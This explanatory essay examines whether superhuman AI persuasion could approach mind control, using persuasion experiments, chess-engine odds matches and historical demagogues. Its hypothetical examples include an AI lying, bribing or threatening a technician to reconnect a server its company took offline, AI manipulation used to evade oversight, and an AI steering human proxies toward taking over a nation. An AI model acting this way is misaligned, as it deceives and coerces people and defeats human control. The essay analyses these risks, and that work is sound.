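# Whether persuasive ability has a ceiling far below mind control

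## What persuasion, manipulation and mind control mean

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how persuasive a speaker far more intelligent than any human could be. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, said in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "great confidence" that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed, though he worries about AI much more than Caplan does.

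Effective Altruism Forum user trevor1 has close to the opposite intuition. They think some text of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) could write it.

These two claims could both be right. Caplan is talking about using ten words to get one unwilling man to do something he has every reason to refuse. The forum post is about using up to 200 words to get a third of the public to adopt a belief that requires almost no sacrifice. In much of the disagreement over "superpersuasion", each side seems to picture a different listener and a different request.

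The dispute matters because an AI system without a body might still act in the physical world by persuading people to do things for it. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, counts this among the few ways such a system could start causing harm there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says manipulation could also help AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where people lose control of them. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests, as a reasonable guess, that persuasion across a whole society would play a significant part in a quarter of catastrophes from misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI could, without anything like mind control, pick a portfolio of human proxies and help them take over a nation.

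### Talk, trickery, money and force

Suppose an AI system is trying to get a technician to reconnect a server that the company has taken offline. It could show him test results that prove the server is safe. It could tell him, falsely, that his manager has approved. It could offer him money, or threaten to publish his private messages. Or it could take over the building's locks, screens and phones until his only sensible option is to reconnect the server. The technician reconnects the server in every case, but the AI relies on words alone only when it shows him the test results or lies to him.

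*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. The target can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, while manipulation deceives people or exploits their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they would endorse. Citing the test results is rational persuasion, and lying about the manager is manipulation.

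Persuasion and manipulation can be hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a harder case, in which a speaker appeals to reason but gives false reasons. A chatbot that cites invented statistics deceives people even though it appears to persuade them rationally.

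Many definitions add that manipulation is covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes it as often hiding the influencer's intentions or getting around the target's deliberate scrutiny. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation has to be covert, but there is some evidence that covertness affects the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had previously moved people a lot. Some participants first saw a card disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. Disclosure weakened the effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated two points or more. So at least some apparent persuasive skill depends on the listener not knowing that anyone is trying to persuade them.

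It would be a mistake, though, to treat manipulation as a stronger grade of persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, and in one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. On public policy those tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people. (In finance and health the instructed version did do better on some measures.)

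Trade, bribery and threats are different again, because they move the listener with goods, cash or the power to hurt. In *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a writer for the play-money prediction site Manifold describes promising to settle a market as "NO" unless other users persuaded the writer to settle it as "YES". The writer put the chance of holding out at about 80%. A month of arguments, guilt trips and bad ratings followed, and one user threatened to cut off his own toes. The writer eventually gave in, swayed by around $4,000 in donations to charity and by one user's side bet with his son. If an AI had persuaded the writer using $4,000 that somebody gave it, it isn't clear that the AI would deserve the credit. The writer suggests comparing persuaders by what they spend per unit of persuasion, but admits that nobody knows how to define the unit.

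Arguments about superpersuasion often stall because people use the word differently. Some take it to mean an ordinary conversation that ends with the listener mysteriously agreeing, and dismiss it as magic. Others include blackmail, bribery and elaborate fraud, and find it obvious that a machine able to dig up everybody's secrets will outdo any human con artist. It helps to include deception and the exploitation of weaknesses in the term, since they work through communication, and to exclude payments, real threats and control of a person's surroundings. A bluff, meaning a threat the speaker cannot carry out, is a lie and so counts as manipulation.

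Superhuman persuasion is persuasion more effective than that of the best human persuaders on the same task. Mind control is the power to reliably make any person do or believe anything through communication alone, which requires far more than superhuman persuasion. A sales bot that closes 12% of calls when the best human closes 10% is superhuman, but it still fails to make a sale on 88% of calls.

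### A ladder of levels

*Levels of superpersuasion*, written in a single day, lists levels of persuasive ability between these extremes and is meant as a list for people to disagree over.

| Level | Example | The author's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convinces you of a well-supported idea it is explaining, but not to join it on a romantic getaway | AI has already got here |
| 2. Ordinary human | Matches the best car salesman at the local dealership | Achievable, though an AI has no money, status or company to offer in return |
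| 3. Charismatic leader | Gets you to devote your life to its cause | Near the limit of what humans have managed, and heavily dependent on the situation |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Does the same to a great many people at once, with a pitch for each | Probably possible, and "could be quite scary" |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Gets you to do some things you would never normally do, by means that seem spooky | Would be surprising |
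| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Plays a noise like a dial-up modem and your arm moves an inch to the left | Would be very surprising |

On this ladder, superhuman persuasion starts just above level 3, and mind control appears only at level 5. The author's case for the top two levels relies on hypnosis and on inputs specially built to make AI models err. The case against them is mostly about bandwidth, since an AI limited to text or sound may not be able to learn enough about a brain, or send enough information into it, to steer it precisely.

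The levels don't all measure the same thing, however. Level 3 involves a bigger request than level 2, level 4a adds more listeners, and levels 4b and 5 introduce a new mechanism. An AI could reach level 4a without influencing any one person more than a gifted preacher does. Someone who says that persuasion "tops out at level 3" might be predicting that no one can influence a person more than a great leader does, or might be making the separate prediction that no one can influence more people.

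### Three different ceilings

A ceiling is the largest effect that a persuader, however skilled, could have under stated conditions. Headroom is the distance between the best performance so far and that ceiling. Both depend on the conditions, and people in this debate tend to have one of three sets in mind.

Caplan's remark concerns an extreme case of a single encounter, and even in a single encounter the format matters as well as the speaker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for political positions with British adults, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. They also showed some participants a 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another. A limit on how far ten words can persuade someone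 is therefore weak evidence about the limit for a ten-minute conversation.

Persuasion can also mean influencing one person over months or years. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that prolonged interaction allows persuasion in steps small enough to escape notice. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares it to falling in love with someone you know is bad for you, and speculates that an AI could produce strong feelings about a topic of its choice within three months. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a month after a single conversation, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A hundred conversations might do far more than one if their effects didn't fade, but they wouldn't build on each other if each effect disappeared before the next conversation.

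The last ceiling applies to a population. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warns that AI could persuade millions of people directly, without waiting for them to persuade one another, and so change mass opinion quickly. At this scale, a small effect per person can be enough. Moving 2% of voters from one candidate to the other closes a four-point gap, and no voter need feel anything unusual. But a population also contains rival persuaders. On Manifold, the harder one side pushed, the harder the other side pushed back. A private conversation may have no such opponent, which is one reason results from one setting don't carry over to another.

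### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most numbers in this field come from one experimental design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasive message or conversation (the treatment group) or to something without persuasive content (the control group), and everyone rates the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues define the persuasive effect as the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points.

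Suppose both groups start at an average of 30, and after the conversation the treatment group averages 40 and the control group 32. The persuasive effect is 40 − 32 = 8 points. The treatment group moved ten points, but it would probably have moved two of those without the conversation, perhaps because being asked twice makes people think again.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with static cards that argued for one side, so their results show what the AI added to one-sided reading. Those results are not comparable with effects measured against a control group that saw no persuasion.

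Suppose all ten people in that treatment group went from 30 to 40. They would all still disagree with the statement, but a little less firmly. Now suppose instead that eight rose to 32, as the control group did, and two rose to 72. The average is 40 and the persuasive effect is 8 points in both cases, but only in the second has anybody changed sides. Because the average doesn't show this difference, Akbulut and colleagues separately count the people whose belief strengthened in the direction they already leaned and those who crossed the midpoint.

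In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with a chatbot. Average belief in the first trial fell by 16.5 points from 83.8, according to the Such Science article *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%*. That is a large effect for the field, but it still leaves the average at about 67, on the believing side of the scale, and only a little over a quarter of participants became uncertain about their theory. The "20%" in the headline is the drop as a fraction of the starting belief, not the share of believers who gave up their theory.

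Economists have a measure that gets closer to conversion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate, which estimates what share of the people who received a message, and were not already persuaded, changed their behaviour:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do the thing in question, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it without the message. If everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group saw the message, and 40% of the treatment group signed a petition against 30% of the control group, the difference is 10 points. Since 30% would have signed anyway, only 70% were left to persuade, so the rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. Mind control would mean a rate close to 100% for any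 audience and any request.

Success at changing people's attitudes may not predict success at changing their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people about real petitions, and in the second experiment the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. (The earlier figures were points on a rating scale, not shares of people.) Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, the effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated, at 0.05. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Getting a sympathiser to sign is useful to a campaign, but it falls far short of the test proposed in *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, which is to get someone to do something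 they have deliberately decided not to do.

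## What games show about skill ceilings, and where persuasion differs

People who expect a superintelligence to be extraordinarily persuasive often reason from board games. The best human chess players once seemed about as good as anyone could get, and then computers overtook them and kept improving. Perhaps AI could surpass the best human persuaders in the same way. That depends on why greater skill helps so much in chess, and on whether conversations work the same way.

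### How skill pays in chess and Go

Chess ratings put a number on the gap between two players. Under the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, player A's expected score against player B is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, a win scores 1 and a draw scores a half. Players with equal ratings expect 0.5 each. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and A expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is −2 and A expects 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and the scale has no top. In its rating regulations, the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), treats a perfect score as implying no definite rating gap at all, and prints 800 points only as a notional figure.

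A strong player doesn't need brilliant moves to get results like these. Suppose that each exchange of moves gives one side or the other a small advantage, always of the same size, and that the first player to get ten advantages ahead wins. If A wins each exchange with probability $p$, A's chance of winning the game is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{10}}$$

With $p$ = 0.55 this comes to 88%, and with $p$ = 0.60 it comes to 98%. If a single exchange settled the game, the chances would be only 55% and 60%. Real chess doesn't fit this model exactly, since one blunder can undo forty good moves, but a long game does give a slightly better player many chances to use that advantage.

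Some games reward skill much more than others. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) discusses a measure called depth, the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Each step is worth about 70 Elo points. Go has a depth of at least 40, chess at least 16, backgammon about 4 and poker 1 or 2.

Poker's low figure needs careful interpretation, because professionals make a living at the game by playing so many hands that the luck evens out. So a game's apparent depth depends on how long a match lasts as well as on how much there is to know. It also depends on who is playing and what counts as a game. Cauwet and colleagues point out that "who was born first" would be very deep by this measure.

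Superhuman chess also resembles human chess more than one might expect. DeepMind's AlphaZero, revealed in 2017, learned chess in under a day without seeing a human game, and rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It controls the centre, protects its king and wins material much as human masters do, only more consistently. A superhuman persuader might likewise rely on evidence, flattery and good timing, without finding anything like the modem noise that moves your arm.

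### Playing without a rook

Persuaders usually start at a disadvantage, because their listeners may already disagree or have something to lose by agreeing. A closer comparison might be odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without a piece.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs odds matches for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, once estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. A queen is worth nine pawns on the usual count. By that arithmetic an engine rated around 3,500 should play like a 1,700-rated club player without its queen, and any grandmaster should crush it. In practice, Kaufman now reports, a human needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz (games of a few minutes). Results at other handicaps have been similarly lopsided:

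| Leela gives up | Pace | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Slow (90 minutes a side, plus 30 seconds a move) | 17 players with an average rating of about 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players | Lost 14–20 |
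| A knight | Faster than classical | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| A knight | Slow | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Lost the match |

The slow games at rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Players earned prize money for wins and draws, and Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to a dozen games at once. Nobody beat it with an accuracy score (how well a player's moves hold up under engine analysis) below 97%. Some people lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

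Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Xiong's win came after several days, and several other grandmasters tried and failed.

Leela gets these results by playing moves that are hard for humans to handle rather than the objectively best ones. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) explains that the engine goes for the "trickiest" move and avoids trading pieces unless it has to. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler likewise thinks that at piece odds the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake, then repeats the process.

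In the toy model above, this can overcome a large deficit. A stronger player who starts five advantages behind is halfway to defeat. If they win 55% of exchanges, they win about 65% of games instead of 88%. If they win 60% of exchanges, they still win 87% of games.

Skill can make up for a handicap that looks decisive, and even experts misjudged how much it could. Kaufman doubts that anyone foresaw this when the project began. The result should make people a little less confident that a persuader's weak case keeps the listener safe.

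Time to think helps the human a great deal, though. Kaufman estimates that the difference between blitz and slow play at rook odds is about 600 rating points. Liang lost heavily in faster games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concluded that even strong players needed longer time controls to stay competitive. Benjamin then played eight slow games over three days, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that he narrowly won.

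Participants in the queen-for-knight games found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. A draw was no use to anyone who wanted the prize. This matters for persuasion because a person facing a pushy salesman needs only the equivalent of a draw, which is not buying anything.

### The man in the top tier

People are often bad at judging how much skill lies above their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, wrote a story about this, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). It follows Mr. Humman, a small-town club player who believes that chess has a "top tier", which players enter once they know all the key ideas, and that nobody in it is really better than anybody else.

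Humman gives himself a 40% chance when a young woman called Tessa asks how he would do against a visiting International Master. She checks her phone and tells him that he would need a rating of about 2330 for that. (A 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of 70 points, and an International Master has at least 2400.) Humman loses, doesn't notice how badly, and blames luck. He then proposes teaming up with the master so that each can cover the other's weaknesses. By the end he is using the same reasoning to deny that any machine could be smarter than a human, and tiny robots then kill both of them.

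Several readers complained that Humman is a straw man. Another objected that a move might be good against one sort of player and bad against another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so it may not be possible to rank players from worst to best. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games contain such cycles, but that the cycles shrink quickly relative to differences in skill as play approaches the strongest strategies. Cycles also matter mostly between players of similar strength, so they wouldn't help Humman.

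Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, might persist to higher skill levels in persuasion than in games. The person best placed to win over a trade unionist may be hopeless with a banker, and it isn't obvious that more skill would remove the difference unless one speaker could learn to be both kinds of person.

The parable works well against the claim that human persuaders already know every trick, but less well against the claim that knowing more tricks wouldn't help much, because that claim is about how listeners respond.

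### Two ways to have little headroom

Some tasks are so easy that they leave little room above human performance. Two careful people always draw at tic-tac-toe, and a superintelligence would draw with either of them. Persuasion is clearly not one of these tasks. Good salespeople fail on most calls, and *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text.

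The other possibility is that the task is so unpredictable that nobody can do it well. Weather forecasts, for instance, become useless after about ten days because small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, and even a vastly better forecaster would run into this limit. If the errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about ten days of useful forecasts, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

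Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a short LessWrong post that persuasion probably has a low ceiling of this kind. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There are no clear examples of extraordinary political talent. Famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and being the right person at the right moment explains their success better.
2. There are no strong examples of extraordinary persuasion elsewhere. Hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to work. Sales takes some skill, but past a fairly low bar success depends mainly on finding the right audience and making a lot of attempts.
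3. High skill ceilings are rare, and typically occur in formal systems with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise.
4. Persuasion is noisy and depends heavily on context, and people resist when they sense hostility.
5. So the ceiling on persuasion is probably fairly modest.

The point about politicians is weaker than it looks because they run in so few elections. A candidate with a 100-point rating advantage over average opponents would win 64% of her elections against them. She would win two in a row 41% of the time, compared with 25% for an average candidate. We can't tell from two victories whether she was talented or lucky, so a shortage of repeat winners is only weak evidence that the talent doesn't exist.

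The point about salespeople may even support the other side. If selling mostly depends on finding the right audience and making many attempts, a machine that can sift through millions of people and talk to them all at once should sell a great deal. But it would do so without any special power over a particular customer.

The argument from noise is harder to dispute. In another post, Gietelink Oldenziel makes it more precise by comparing how much a forecaster has to know with how much that knowledge helps. In his example, someone flips 100 fair coins and counts the heads, then flips another coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads in the first 100. Recording the count takes about 4.4 bits of information. But the count is nearly always close to 50, so knowing it removes only about 0.007 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the last flip. (He gives 0.02 bits, but the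 smaller figure strengthens his point.) If people's reactions to arguments resemble that last flip, a superintelligence could learn an enormous amount about someone and still predict their reactions little better than by guessing.

Even then, if choosing the right pitch raises the success rate from 50% to 51%, it persuades 10,000 more people in every million. Poker skill likewise barely shows in one hand but shows clearly in a year's winnings.

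A persuader also doesn't have to predict everything in advance. A good pinball player can't tell you where the ball will be in a minute, but can keep it within reach of the flippers. Someone in a conversation can similarly watch how the listener reacts and adjust. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) takes a similar view of AI in general, accepting that prediction has real limits but doubting that they do much to cap what AI could achieve. But steering an unpredictable system requires staying in contact with it, just as a pinball player can no longer influence the ball once it drains.

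Two commenters disagreed with Gietelink Oldenziel's post in nearly opposite ways. One accepted his argument for mass persuasion, where everyone hears the same message and a few broad facts about the public mostly determine the outcome. They rejected it for individuals, because there is abundant data about almost everyone online and most people's preferences are inconsistent enough to exploit. The other thought that mass persuasion plainly works, because people who are persuaded will enforce and spread the message, but that attempts to overpower a specific person are unreliable.

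A third commenter suggested a way to combine the two. They imagined a politician who spends 15 minutes alone with you and spontaneously says one thing after another that you already believe. No human politician has time to do this for every voter, but an AI might.

Others argued that some humans are much more charismatic than others, and that general intelligence correlates with success in almost every field, even among the most able. Gietelink Oldenziel partly agreed, but replied that the correlation isn't that strong and differs by field, and that in hard-to-predict fields the returns to more intelligence would diminish rapidly. Experiments can measure how much human persuaders differ, but even a large difference between the best and worst wouldn't show how far persuasive ability can extend beyond the best human, just as nobody could have worked out AlphaZero's rating by studying grandmasters.

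### A listener doesn't have to play

Yudkowsky's parable is awkward support for superhuman persuasion, because Tessa out-argues Humman for most of the story and never changes his mind about anything important. When the chess master takes Humman's last rook with better moves, Humman has to accept the loss, but no rule makes him give up an opinion when Tessa out-argues him in the grocery shop. The master gets further than Tessa by guessing what kind of words Humman is vulnerable to and giving him one small compliment, after which Humman beams and asks whether he should turn professional.

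Chess players also have to keep moving while their clocks run, and each move could be the mistake Leela needs to win from a rook down, whereas a listener can say "I'll think about it" and leave. In the toy model, the winner had to get ten advantages ahead, but the political conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged seven turns. If each turn were worth at most one advantage, nobody could get ten ahead in that time, however well they argued.

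No amount of skill can persuade someone who always refuses, just as no amount of skill can beat a competent tic-tac-toe player. Caplan seems to have something like this in mind when he dismisses the ten words. But people who never listen miss good advice, fair deals and accurate warnings, so nearly everyone listens to some extent. The Manifold writer who had promised to hold out stayed in the argument for a month, which gave the other users time to find an offer that worked.

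Persuasion is also harder to practise than chess. A chess engine can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won each game. An AI can rehearse its arguments on a simulated listener, but the simulation may be wrong about what moves real people, and practising on real people is slow and expensive. This obstacle may not last, since AI companies hold enormous numbers of real conversations, and in some of them the user says they have changed their mind.

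Humans may also be closer to the ceiling in persuasion than they were in chess. People have depended on persuading one another, and presumably on resisting persuasion, for as long as they have been able to talk, whereas their survival never depended on playing chess well. This is a reason to expect superhuman persuasion to arrive later than superhuman chess and to have less headroom, though the results that Clark reports suggest there is at least some.

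### When persuaders compete

Chess becomes a much better model when two persuaders compete for the same audience. If the sales bot from earlier, which closes 12% of its calls, and the best human, who closes 10%, each call 1,000 similar customers, the bot makes 120 sales on average and the human makes 100. Allowing for luck, the bot sells more about 92% of the time, which corresponds to an Elo lead of more than 400 points. With 10,000 customers each, the bot wins practically every time, though its chance of persuading any one customer is still 12%.

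This sort of rating can't settle the argument about mind control, because it only compares persuaders with each other. With a large enough audience, one persuader could be rated hundreds of points above another because it moves people by three points on a 100-point scale and its rival moves them by two.

Rivals can also cancel each other out. Suppose two campaigns talk to the same voter, each can move him ten points in its own direction, and the effects add up. He ends where he began. If one campaign gets a better AI and can now move him twelve points, he shifts by two. Both campaigns are very persuasive by the standards of current experiments, but the outcome depends on the small difference between them. A shift that small might decide a close election but would not make him hand over his savings.

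If only one campaign has such an AI, or only one gets to speak to him, he moves the full ten or twelve points. So the best persuader's skill may matter less than whether anyone comparable is arguing the other side. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes seeking power over others as a zero-sum game against everyone else on Earth, including the people being targeted, and expects many more people to compete if AI makes the contest more equal. On questions with organised people on both sides, there would then probably be much more argument and fairly small net shifts.

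Many attempts at persuasion have only one organised side, though. When a fraudster phones a pensioner, no competing persuader calls to argue against the transfer. In such cases the persuader has to overcome the listener's own beliefs, interests and suspicion, and being more persuasive than others doesn't guarantee success. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address this situation when they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests.

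Judged debates are like games because the judge has to pick a winner, and even a slight edge can earn a whole win. Testing how well an AI persuades a judge against a human opponent would show which debater is better, and that can be what counts in a courtroom or an election. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* includes the view that such a test is likely to be "completely meaningless" as a measure of superhuman persuasion, which seems too strong. But the test wouldn't show how far either debater could move someone who is free to ignore them both.

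## The argument from history's most persuasive people

Many speakers in history have persuaded listeners who were free to walk away to give them their money, their loyalty or their lives. People who expect superhuman persuasion to be very powerful often cite these cases. They argue that the most persuasive people in history were nowhere near the limit, and that greater intelligence would supply what those people lacked. If both premises are right, the ceiling on persuasion is far above anything yet seen.

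### From Hubbard to Muhammad

Two bloggers, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, argued about the first premise in an exchange that writers on AI still quote. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the science-fiction writer who founded Scientology, but doubted it could become a "super-Hubbard" whose cult would attract even people who would normally never join one.

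Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value yet observed. Socrates might have decided that nothing could be colder than 40°F, since Athens rarely got colder than that. The real limit is about −460°F, which physicists found through theory and careful experiment. Nobody has done comparable work on manipulation, so Alexander assumes that someone could be more manipulative than anyone has been so far.

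Alexander also denies that Hubbard was the most persuasive person in history. He argues that people stop using the word "cult" for anyone who does much better. He ranks Hitler above Hubbard, as someone who joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany in about ten years (it was closer to fourteen). He ranks Muhammad higher still, and calls him a genius at creating movements, not an evil or manipulative man. Muhammad was a merchant who started by converting his own family and died as the ruler of Arabia. Alexander worries about something even more persuasive than Muhammad.

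The record set by history's most persuasive people isn't a limit on persuasive ability, because it depends partly on how many people have tried. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, the best of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. The best of a trillion would be about 7.0, so the 6.7 figure reflects how many people have lived rather than a maximum level of skill.

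But some observed extremes are close to a limit. A single cell in the human eye can respond to one photon, and no eye could detect less. So the analogy with absolute zero is a reason to be unsure where the ceiling is, but not a reason to think it's far away.

Alexander's ranking also rises with the number of followers, which is different from what nostalgebraist asked about. Hubbard's most committed followers signed contracts for a billion years of service, and it isn't obvious that the average Nazi voter was more devoted.

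Alexander mentions people who hated Hitler, went to a speech out of curiosity and ended up pledging their lives to him. These listeners were hostile, so this is the right sort of evidence, but someone who came home still hating Hitler had no story worth repeating, so we can't tell how often the speeches worked. In July 1932, the Nazis won 37% of the vote, their best result in a free election. That was enough to wreck Germany, but most voters had heard the message for years and still chose someone else.

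The experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans support the first premise more directly, since they show that the best humans are not at the ceiling in text. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an AI limited to human speed and message length only tied with elite debaters who had practised against it. At least some of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, which is less mysterious than what people usually imagine a super-Hubbard doing.

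### How much of it was luck

Hitler's career is also good evidence that circumstances matter more than talent. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, 18% in September 1930 and 37% in July 1932. Hitler's speaking can't have improved enough in four years to explain that rise. The Depression, which put millions of Germans out of work, is a better explanation. His party then lost votes in November 1932, and he became chancellor two months later because conservative politicians who thought they could control him persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. Alexander cites a later approval rating of 90%, but by then Hitler was jailing his critics.

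Force and organisation matter in Muhammad's case too. By traditional accounts, he won only a small following in his first dozen or so years of preaching in Mecca, and most conversions came once he had a city and an army. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that adults are hard to convert because they already have competing beliefs, and that religions have grown largely through births and conquest.

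Another problem is that we remember the demagogues who succeeded. Suppose that 10,000 people try to become dictators, and 100 of them have an extraordinary gift for persuasion. If 2% of the gifted people and 0.1% of the others succeed, we would expect about two gifted dictators and ten ordinary ones. Biographers would see unusual charisma in all twelve, and they would be wrong about ten of them. Yet the gift made people twenty times as likely to succeed, so talent can help enormously even when most successes are due to luck.

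Alexander answers the objection that Hitler was lucky by saying that racism and discontent have always been everywhere, but there has been only one Hitler. This is weak evidence of talent, since several other European countries also fell to dictators between the wars, as we would expect if the conditions of the period explained much of their success.

Napoleon is the closest example of someone winning power from nothing twice. In 1815 he landed in France from exile with about a thousand men, the troops sent to stop him joined him, and he reached Paris within three weeks. But many of those troops had served under him before, and it's hard to imagine him winning over Prussian soldiers the same way.

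*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years in advance, and that such open ambition is far more common among dictators than among the public. That mostly shows that people who don't want power don't seek it. The useful comparison is between dictators and ambitious people who failed, and by the essay's own account, most ambitious people fail.

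Its better reply is that luck matters but an AI could plan around it. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. An AI could also wait for a crisis, or help cause one. It could back many human proxies and drop those who make no progress. If each of 100 proxies had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would succeed.

The proxies' chances probably wouldn't be independent, though. If no demagogue can succeed without a depression or a lost war, and there is a 20% chance of either in the next decade, then even a thousand proxies can't have more than a 20% chance of success in that decade, and waiting longer would help more than adding proxies.

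### What a machine could add

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it absurd to think humans are near the limit of persuasion. He starts with an AI that imitates the best human persuaders, which must be possible because those people exist. He then adds the ability to read every signal the listener gives, unlimited time to think, vast knowledge, practice on simulated listeners, and freedom from stupid or emotional mistakes. The result, he says, would be "a persuasion monster". He admits that he has persuaded hardly anyone of this view, and grants that it's fair to ask how soon AI would gain this ability compared with others.

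Rehearsal is the item on Mowshowitz's list that humans can do least well. He has in mind Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs use. The AI would try a remark on a simulated listener, play the conversation forward and note whether the listener was persuaded. It would repeat this thousands of times, concentrating on the remarks that had worked best, and then say the most promising one to the real listener.

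How much this helps depends on how accurate the simulation is. Suppose the AI rehearses 1,000 pitches whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, using a simulation whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The winning pitch will look about 10 points better than average but will really be about 1 point better, because it won mostly through the simulation's errors. A perfect simulation would find a pitch about 3.2 points better than average. Rehearsing a million pitches on the faulty simulation would add only another half a point. (This assumes bell curves. If a few pitches were vastly better than the rest, searching for them would pay much more.)

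Another argument for the second premise is that one AI could combine the strengths of every human persuader. A commenter who believes in superpersuasion observes that any one salesman, politician or cult leader fails with most people, but that most people are susceptible to someone. If there were 50 styles of persuasion and each worked on a random 5% of the public, an AI that had mastered them all could persuade 92% of people. But if every style worked only on people within the same gullible 10%, the AI could persuade at most 10%.

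The AI would also have to choose the right style early, because a listener who has just heard 49 failed pitches won't be receptive to another. Even if it always chose correctly, it would be only as persuasive to each listener as the human persuader who suited them best.

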